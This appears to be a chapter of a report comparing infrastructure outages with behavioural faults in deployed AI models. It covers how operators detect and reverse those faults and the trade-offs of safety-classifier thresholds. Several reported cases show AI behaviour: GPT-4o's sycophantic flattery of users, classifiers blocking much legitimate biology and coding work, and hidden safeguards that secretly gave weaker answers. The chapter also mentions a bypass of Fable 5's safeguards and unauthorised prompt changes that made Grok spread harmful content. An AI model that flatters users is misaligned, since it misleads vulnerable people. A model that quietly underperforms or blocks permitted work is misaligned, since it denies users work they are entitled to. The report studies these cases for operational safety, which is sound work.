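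The next day, an outage at Workday, which sells personnel and payroll software, affected more than 10,000 companies. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) attributes it to an unintended connection between the company's everyday databases and its disaster recovery environment, a standby system for emergencies. A standby system can cause an outage if it interferes with the service it is meant to protect.

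### OpenAI, December 11, 2024

OpenAI's engineers identified the problem almost as soon as customers noticed it, but they could not reach the control they needed. The company runs its services on hundreds of clusters (groups of machines) managed by a program called Kubernetes. Engineers add and remove software through each cluster's control plane.

To improve reliability, OpenAI introduced a telemetry service, a program that collects measurements, to monitor the control planes. Its settings made every machine in a cluster send demanding requests to the control plane. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that each request took more work in a larger cluster. Larger clusters also had more machines sending requests. If the work per request is proportional to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that number, so a cluster 20 times as large as the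 one used for testing would have to handle 400 times the load.

Engineers had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and found nothing, partly because the problem appeared only in clusters above a certain size. They had also checked how much memory and processing power the service would use in each real cluster, but not how much work it would create for the control plane.

When the control plane fails, machines in the data plane can normally keep running their models, at least for a while, although engineers cannot change what they run. At OpenAI, however, programs found each other through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into a network address, and DNS depended on the control plane. Each machine kept copies of recent addresses, which stayed valid for a while after the control plane failed and then expired over about 20 minutes. As the copies expired, programs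 lost contact with each other and sent more requests for addresses, which added to the load on the control plane.

The stored addresses hid the damage while the rollout continued. OpenAI's timeline, in Pacific time, runs as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 pm | Rollout to the clusters begins |
| 3:13 pm | Automated alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers begin to notice problems; engineers identify the cause |
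| 3:20 pm | Rollout reaches the last cluster |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers begin moving traffic away from affected clusters |
| 3:40 pm | Disruption reaches its peak |
| 4:36 pm | First cluster recovers |
| 7:38 pm | All clusters have recovered |

The rollout took 29 minutes, and stored addresses could hide a failure for up to 20 minutes. By the time the first clusters showed the full effect, the change could have reached most of the others. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI says it deployed the service at 3:12 pm, which would have left even less time to see a problem. A gradual release offers little protection if the next group receives the change before harm can appear in the previous one. The rollout also continued for seven minutes after the alerts and four minutes after engineers found the cause.

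To fix the problem, engineers had to remove the telemetry service by sending an instruction to the control plane, which was too overloaded with requests from that service to accept it. The first cluster did not recover until 80 minutes after they had identified the cause. The main delay was in gaining access to the control plane, whereas in Cloudflare's November outage it was in diagnosing the problem.

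The engineers tried three repairs at once. They shrank the clusters so that fewer machines sent requests. They blocked network access to the control planes' administrative functions, which kept out new demanding requests and gave the servers time to recover. They also added capacity so that the servers could work through the waiting requests. These measures gave the engineers access to enough control planes to start removing the service. Some clusters still had trouble because many programs were downloading what they needed at the same time, and engineers had to intervene manually.

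These repairs were improvised, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) notes that any of them could have made the outage worse. The post also mentions Facebook's 2021 outage, when network failures kept engineers from reaching its data centres in the normal way and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate.

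According to a post on the engineering blog ahmet.im, the telemetry service only triggered OpenAI's outage, and the deeper cause was that DNS depended on the control plane. The post raises the question of why OpenAI's DNS servers did not keep giving out old addresses, as a common alternative would have. Kubernetes can also give administrators' requests priority over those from automated programs, but according to the post, this would probably help only a little. Removing the dependence on the control plane from DNS would still have left engineers locked out, but ChatGPT might have kept working while they found a way in.

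OpenAI acknowledged that it had no guaranteed way into an overloaded control plane and promised to build break-glass access. It also said it would make the data plane less dependent on the control plane.

### Circular dependencies

In a circular dependency, two systems each need the other to be working, so neither can recover first. In OpenAI's case, engineers had to remove the telemetry service before the control plane could recover, but they needed a working control plane to remove it.

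Cloudflare's customers ran into a similar loop during an outage in November 2025. To log in to the dashboard, they had to pass a check by Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that distinguishes people from bots, but Turnstile depended on the network that had failed. Customers who were not already logged in and had no access token for their own programs could not change their settings, for instance to turn off the feature that was breaking their websites.

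Other companies use Cloudflare Access to control who can log in to their internal systems. From the start of the outage until engineers bypassed the faulty program at 13:05, most users who tried to log in got an error page. People who had logged in earlier could continue working. Cloudflare says that none of the failed attempts let anyone reach the internal systems. Access had failed closed, which is sensible for a login system because failing open would admit strangers, but it also shuts out people who might be trying to repair something.

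The outages also affected Cloudflare's own staff, because the company protects its internal tools with its own products. Cloudflare explains that if an outage takes those products down, engineers lose their usual access to the tools they need to fix it. Before the outages, only a handful of people had emergency "break-glass" access, and it covered only some of the tools. Cloudflare has since added backup routes and practised using them.

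The group was kept small because an attacker could steal, or an employee could misuse, any emergency account that bypasses normal checks. Cloudflare still regards strict access controls as right for a security company, even though they slowed its response. An operator can reduce this conflict by preparing emergency access carefully, but giving more people a way around the controls always adds some risk.

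### Switching off a model

A switch that stops an AI model is itself software, and it can contain mistakes that stay hidden until someone uses it in a new situation. For example, Claude Fable 5's safety classifier sends the requests it blocks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic found a serious problem with Opus 4.8 and switched it off, the classifier would still label requests for rerouting there. A well-designed system would refuse these requests or send them elsewhere, but a badly designed one might let them through to Fable 5 or return errors, as Cloudflare's firewall did when it looked for results that the kill switch had prevented. Testing the switch on a model that no other system relied on would not show which of these would happen.

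The switch can also fail if the operator can't log in, the system can't confirm that they have permission, or the instruction can't reach the servers. One fault can interrupt these steps and disable other safety measures at the same time. *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that database maintenance at OpenAI on November 21, 2026 brought down a service that handles authentication for all of the company's products. The outage affected login, ChatGPT conversations, and the Moderations endpoint, which developers use to check text for harmful content. A developer who used that endpoint to check the answers of another company's model could have lost the check while the model kept running. Their program would then have had to let answers through unchecked or block them all.

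Making a service more reliable can make this kind of lockout more dangerous. OpenAI wants its data plane to keep running for longer without the control plane, as Cloudflare's data centres can with Quicksilver. This helps users in most failures, but if the fault is in the model's behaviour, the model will keep giving harmful answers after the operator has lost the normal means of stopping it. In December 2024 the services failed along with the controls. If only the controls had failed, engineers who needed to stop a model would have had to find another way, such as blocking network traffic to the machines running it.

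## Why are faults in a model's behaviour slower to find than crashes?

Web servers attach a status code to every response. Codes in the 200s mean the request succeeded, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. Monitoring software can count the failures without interpreting the content of the responses. Cloudflare normally sees very few failures, so its November 2025 outage stood out within minutes.

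A model that flatters its users, loses track of a task or reasons less carefully still returns a success code, and its answers still arrive on time and in the right format. To notice the fault, someone has to read the answers or score them automatically, and know roughly what better answers would look like. One bad answer is weak evidence of a fault, because the quality of a model's answers to the same question can vary from one minute to the next. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published accounts of faults in their models' behaviour, and most of those faults lasted for days or weeks.

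### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI was preparing an update to make better use of feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and recent data. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI later judged that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together had weakened its main reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right.

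OpenAI engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*). OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give one group of users the new version while another group keeps the old one. A version that staff called HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

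The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the team had only an impression to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

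OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the model's extravagant praise. One user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, and the model replied with enthusiastic encouragement (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*).

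OpenAI staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. On Tuesday Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that all free users had the older version again and that paying users would probably get it later that day.

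### Patching the prompt and restoring the model

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives the wording of the prompt before and after OpenAI changed it. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the new one told it to be warm but honest and to avoid flattery. An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt for the model's flattery. The company later confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. So OpenAI could reduce the harm before it had correctly diagnosed the fault.

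But the new prompt did not change the model's weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder (2025), suggested that prompting alone cannot easily reverse sycophancy a model has learned in training. OpenAI claimed only that the prompt mitigated much of the negative impact.

The rollback replaced the weights, which removed everything the update had added, good and bad. Its success depended on the version OpenAI restored, a late March update known internally as GG that was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Every user had the older model within about a day, but the flattery continued in a milder form. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o with a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

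The Times identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in hospital. These cases show that a fault in a model's behaviour can be far more serious than an annoying tone. The investigation doesn't link each case to a particular version, so it can't show how many crises a more complete rollback would have prevented.

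A sillier fault took even longer to remove. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and other creatures more and more often, without failing any test. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked them to check for "goblin" too. Use of the word had risen by 175%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

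The problem grew worse with GPT-5.4, and staff traced most of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. This accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. A reward signal meant to encourage the personality had favoured metaphors involving creatures, and these had spread to answers that didn't use the personality. OpenAI retired "Nerdy" in mid-March 2026 and removed the signal from training. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same fault, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool. As with GPT-4o, the prompt change was a stopgap that didn't correct the fault in the weights.

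### Claude, August and September 2025

A fault in the software that runs a model can also make the model worse while its weights and prompt stay the same. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three such faults that Anthropic had at once in the summer of 2025.

On August 5, Anthropic's routing system began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for a coming version that could read much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how the company distributed work among its servers made this much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also notes. When a request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually followed it there,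 so some users had a run of poor answers while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

On August 25, a configuration mistake on servers that use Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some answers. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one by calculating how probable it is. The mistake sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and some code contained obvious errors.

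At about the same time, engineers released new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug occasionally removed the most probable token from consideration. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, not knowing that it also hid this bug. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug was very hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

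Anthropic's tests missed these bugs, partly because Claude often still reaches a good answer after an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints were also inconsistent, because each bug had its own symptoms and affected different models at different rates. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. The company had no established way to match complaints with recent changes to its systems.

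Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic isolate the bugs, according to *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on the company's status page. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on the servers that answer real users.

Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was surprised that Anthropic seemed to have no unit tests, which check a small piece of code by itself, and that it planned to rely mainly on more evaluations of the model. The criticism is partly fair for the compiler bug, because a program could check directly whether the most probable token was missing, without anyone judging the quality of the answer. But the bug appeared only under certain conditions, so the test would have had to run in many different configurations.

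### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 caused similar confusion. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users reporting very different symptoms depending on when and how they used the tool. Anthropic gave the dates and causes in its April 23 report.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much faster answers. Anthropic accepted this trade-off and explained it to users in the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Much of the delay in reversing the change came from trying to keep the new default. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but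 most people left it at medium, and the company restored the higher default on April 7.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it in later steps. On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a caching bug, it instead deleted old reasoning at every later step of that session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive.

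The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce. One, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

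On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction asking the model to use no more than 25 words between actions, and no more than 100 in its final response unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

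The changes looked like random variation because they affected different people at different times. A user who had chosen high effort would not have noticed the new default, and one who never left a session idle for an hour would not have hit the caching bug. By Anthropic's dates, those two problems overlapped for 12 days. Both had ended by April 10, and the length limit took effect six days later, so some users may have seen the tool get worse, recover and get worse again.

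Averages hide faults of this kind. If a bug reduces the quality of answers by 20% in one session out of ten, the average falls by only 2%, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Comparing affected sessions with unaffected ones would show the full 20% drop, but engineers can do that only if they already suspect what separates the two groups.

Outsiders sometimes have useful evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all of these findings, though the symptoms closely match the three causes. Another user pointed out that people working with the model notice poor answers, but in an automated process the damage may not show until several tasks later.

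Complaints about a model's behaviour can have several causes rather than one large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of reports that Codex had declined around the launch of a new model in September 2025. The team's own use and its main product measurements showed nothing wrong. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags to reduce the number of possible causes, and improved the feedback command so that they could trace a complaint to the exact hardware behind it. They found slightly worse results on some older machines, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At least part of the decline came from the way people were using the tool, because more sessions had grown so long that the model had to replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which made it less accurate.

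### Grok, and who may change a prompt

Anthropic tested its length limit for weeks before release, but someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions without any review. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 am Pacific time on May 14, 2025 directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. On the social network X, Grok began answering unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog, with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa.

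Users spotted the fault, and xAI fixed it after a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The company said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, but did not say who had made it or how they had gained such extensive access. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a similar case in February, when instructions kept Grok from naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation, a change xAI attributed to a former OpenAI employee.

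A rule that colleagues must review each prompt gives little protection if the system accepts unreviewed prompts. After the May incident, xAI promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing prompts without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Less than two months later, harmful instructions reached Grok by another route. At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code that ran before posts reached the model and mistakenly added a set of old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8, but the update was live for 16 hours in all before they disabled the bot on X. They identified the lines responsible by removing instructions and observing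 the results. One line told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

A review of only the main prompt file could have missed this change, because other code added the text. Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts, and called for xAI to publish every new prompt automatically. Automatic publication would still not reveal text that a program adds later, unless xAI recorded the full instructions the model received.

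Tight control over prompts can slow emergency repairs, because operators sometimes make those repairs by changing a prompt. If OpenAI had required weeks of tests before changing GPT-4o's prompt, it would have lost its quickest way to reduce the flattery. A second person's approval takes much less time than a full set of tests, so an operator can reasonably require it even in an emergency. For ordinary changes to Claude Code's prompt, Anthropic now promises a broad set of tests on each model, and it has built tools that make the changes easier to review and audit.

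A model's answers depend on more than its prompt. After xAI removed the February instructions, Grok remained more cautious when users asked the same questions about Musk and Trump. The Decoder suspected the company was also using other methods, such as further training.

### Detection times compared

The times in the table are counted from when the change began to reach the live service. The table includes the outages at Cloudflare and OpenAI for comparison.

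| Fault | Time to detect | Time to first effective mitigation | Time to full reversal or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare outage, November 2025 | 3 minutes | 1 hour 37 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| OpenAI outage, December 2024 | 22 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes (first cluster) | 4 hours 47 minutes |
| GPT-4o flattery | about 3 days | about 3 days (new prompt) | about 5 days, to a version that also flattered |
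| Claude: wrong servers | about 4 weeks | 30 days | 44 days |
| Claude: corrupted text | not stated | 8 days | 8 days |
| Claude: compiler bug | not stated | about 10 days (Haiku 3.5) | about 18 days (Opus 3) |
| Claude Code: lower effort | "soon after", from complaints | 34 days | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | not stated | 15 days | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limit | within 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
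| Grok, May 2025 | same day | a few hours | a few hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | by the next morning | 16 hours (bot disabled) | within about 4 days |
| Goblins | after the November 2025 launch | about 4 months | not complete by late April 2026 |

Engineers knew about both crashes within half an hour. The behavioural faults, apart from Grok's, took days or longer to find or fix. For GPT-4o, more than half of the five days had passed before OpenAI decided something was wrong, and it released the new prompt that same night.

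Grok's faults were found quickly because a single reply was enough to reveal them, and Grok posts its replies in public. A 3% drop in coding quality is harder to find because no single answer shows it and most people use Claude Code in private. But a company that isn't looking for a fault can miss it even when it is obvious to readers. For example, Thai characters kept appearing in English answers for eight days.

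These times probably understate how long detection takes, because a small decline that nobody traced to its cause would not appear in the table.

### Would a staged rollout have caught these faults?

A staged rollout reveals a fault only if the operator measures something that the fault makes worse. At Anthropic, a simple check for unexpected characters in the answers from the first few servers would probably have stopped the change that corrupted text from spreading further. Anthropic has since added such a test to its release process.

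The caching bug also had a measurable effect. Whenever the program deleted reasoning from a conversation, it could no longer reuse the stored copy and had to reprocess more text. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. If engineers had released the change to a small group and compared how often stored copies were usable with the rate for other users, they might have noticed the bug sooner, even without judging any answers.

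The routing bug shows that a small first stage can be useless by itself. For more than three weeks it affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a share small enough for a cautious first stage, and nobody found it. The change on August 29 then made it much worse. Tests running continuously on those servers might have caught it at either point.

Anyone who read a sample of Grok's replies from a small group of users would easily have recognised them as faulty. But in May, whoever got around the review might also have got around a staged rollout, unless the system enforced both. In July, the old instructions might have passed a staged rollout judged by engagement because, according to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values.

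The same problem applies to two of the Claude Code changes. Anthropic lowered the default effort to make answers faster and added the length limit to make them shorter. Both changes would have looked successful in a staged rollout that tracked speed and length. To detect a loss of quality, the rollout would also have needed a sensitive measure of quality and enough tests to tell a 3% drop from chance. For any change that might make the model less intelligent, Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts, broader tests and "soak periods", in which the change stays in limited use for a while.

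OpenAI had already tested its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, and the results encouraged it to continue. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) helps explain why. In two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers.

Suppose users' approval rises by one point for every point of helpfulness and by half a point for every point of flattery. An update that reduces helpfulness by 2 points and increases flattery by 10 changes approval by

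−2 + (0.5 × 10) = +3.

The model has become less helpful but does better in the test. Including more users would only make the company more certain of the misleading result.

A longer test might have caught the flattery. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted by Nolan, guessed that people prefer flattering answers when they compare two side by side but find them irritating when they are everywhere. OpenAI also said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. But the complaints after the release came from the company's most vocal users, and it is unclear whether the average user would ever have turned against the update. Some people may keep enjoying flattery that harms them.

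OpenAI therefore added a test for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. Under that policy, the testers who thought HH felt off could have stopped the update without quantitative evidence. Testers will sometimes block a harmless update too, and OpenAI may not find out, because users will never have tried it.

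## What happens when a guardrail is tightened for everyone at once?

When an operator tightens a safety classifier, the stricter version checks every user's requests, almost all of which are harmless. Even a small rise in the share it wrongly blocks can affect a very large number of people.

### Thresholds and base rates

A classifier typically scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the system blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, because the two can look alike. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone trying to fix them or someone trying to exploit them.

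Some companies let customers choose the threshold. Google's Model Armor is an optional filter for requests to Gemini models and the models' answers. Customers can set it to act on matches of low confidence and above, or only on those of medium confidence and above, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

The effect of a threshold depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, of which one in 100,000, or 10,000, are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones. The table shows what happens if a stricter setting raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that are blocked, from 0.1% to 0.5% without catching any more harmful requests.

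| Per day | 0.1% false positive rate | 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 1 million | about 5 million |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | about 1% | about 0.2% |

The stricter setting blocks about four million more harmless requests a day, and about 499 of every 500 requests it blocks are harmless. The classifier lets through 99.5% of harmless requests, but these so outnumber harmful ones that the remaining 0.5% make up nearly all the blocked requests.

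In practice, an operator would tighten the classifier to catch more harmful requests, but in this example only 100 are left to catch. Even if the stricter setting caught them all, it would block 40,000 more harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. If each false positive wastes ten cents' worth of a user's time, 40,000 of them waste $4,000 worth, so tightening is still worthwhile if a missed request does more than $4,000 of harm on average. Most missed requests may do no harm, but one that helped someone disable a hospital's computers could do more harm than all the others combined.

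Small false-positive rates also add up over a long task. A programming agent may send a model hundreds of requests during one job. If each of 200 requests had an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, about 18% of jobs would have at least one. At 0.5%, about 63% would. In practice, false positives cluster in work that resembles misuse, such as computer security and biology, so most users would have fewer interruptions and some would have many more.

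An operator can estimate how many more harmless requests a tighter setting would block before enforcing it. Model Armor has an "inspect only" mode, which records what the filter would have caught without blocking anything. Nearly all flagged requests are harmless, so the rise in flags closely approximates the rise in false positives. At a billion requests a day, one minute of traffic would produce about 700 flags at the old setting and 3,500 at the new one. Only about seven harmful requests would arrive in that minute, so the operator would learn very little about whether the new setting caught more of them.

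### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". A classifier without this margin would start blocking at the point where requests become ambiguous between safe and harmful. The margin moves that threshold toward the safe end, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

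The margin makes a harmful request less likely to get through when the classifier underestimates it. It also makes many jailbreaks less useful. A jailbreak often unlocks only one narrow behaviour, and if the margin is wide, the classifier may have been blocking that behaviour purely as a precaution. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor. It is more concerned about jailbreaks that unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and most concerned about "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

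Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. A large margin also has the drawback that people can disagree about how serious a breach is, because getting past the classifier does not necessarily mean getting anything dangerous out of the model.

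### The classifier added in July 2026

Such a disagreement led to Fable 5's suspension in June. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only allowed Fable 5 to do routine defensive work.

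Anthropic nevertheless built a new classifier for Fable 5's return on July 1, accepting that it would wrongly flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Users receive a notice when the classifier sends their request to Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure covers only one technique, not all the harmful requests the classifier might catch. Anthropic published no false positive rate for it, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above with real numbers. US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

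Anthropic was defending its decision to release the model, so it had an interest in describing the original breach as minor. But if its assessment is right, the new classifier prevented little direct harm. The classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could do the same work, so it adds protection in these cases only if Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse them. Without the classifier, though, users might not have had Fable 5 at all, because the government lifted its controls only after Anthropic had built it.

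Within days, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic replied that it would work over the coming weeks to better distinguish misuse from legitimate requests. The new classifier probably did not cause the biology complaints. Anthropic had restricted biology much more severely from the start, and users had had only three days to notice before the suspension.

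### Making a classifier more precise

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and such work can be hard to tell apart from medicine. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic thought that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months, including for users with no interest in biology.

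After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what content is allowed or restricted, to describe benign uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and research that could be used for either benign or harmful purposes. On August 7, about two months after the launch, Anthropic announced that biology-related "fallbacks", in which a less capable model (now Claude Opus 5) takes over, had dropped by about 85% in its tests.

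The size of the drop fits the base-rate example. If the new classifier still catches what it should, roughly 85% of the requests the old one blocked were ones Anthropic was willing to allow. The remaining blocks cover subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is still unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic could have reduced the fallbacks much sooner by raising the threshold, but that would have let more dangerous requests through. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error because the classifier gets better at telling harmful and harmless requests apart. But retraining takes longer, so an operator in a hurry may have to start with a crude classifier and refine it later.

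Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published later in 2026, reports a similar improvement in cybersecurity. Users of Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of this drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them. Most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5 involved finding vulnerabilities, so within months Anthropic was allowing some of the work it had hurried to block.

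Anthropic's test results suggest roughly how much the remaining restrictions reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. When Fable 5.1's classifiers intervened, an older Opus model usually took over the task. The gap of about five points may be partly due to chance, and it may not apply to everyday programming, which could involve security more or less often than the benchmark does.

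Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to security and life-science professionals it has vetted. An operator that vets some users can set a separate threshold for them. Harmful requests should be rarer among these professionals, and false positives harm them more, so a looser threshold makes sense. But vetting takes time, so it can protect legitimate users from an emergency tightening only if they enrolled beforehand.

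### Safeguards that users could not see

Legitimate users can learn from a notice why an answer has changed, but attackers can also learn from it that the classifier has detected something. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it hid one set of safeguards, which applied to requests for help developing advanced AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the details from the system card, Anthropic's document on the model's safety. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and users would not know. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered, or adding a small set of specially trained weights.

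Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If together they sent 0.1% of all requests, the safeguards would weaken up to 30% of the answers they received, or up to 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers began to object within hours. Many argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, also objected to the aim of the limits, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering others. By June 10 Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible.

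*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's fuller explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what it blocks, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which allowed it to "ship quickly with very few false positives". Anthropic now called this the wrong trade-off. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and give programs using the API a reason for each refusal.

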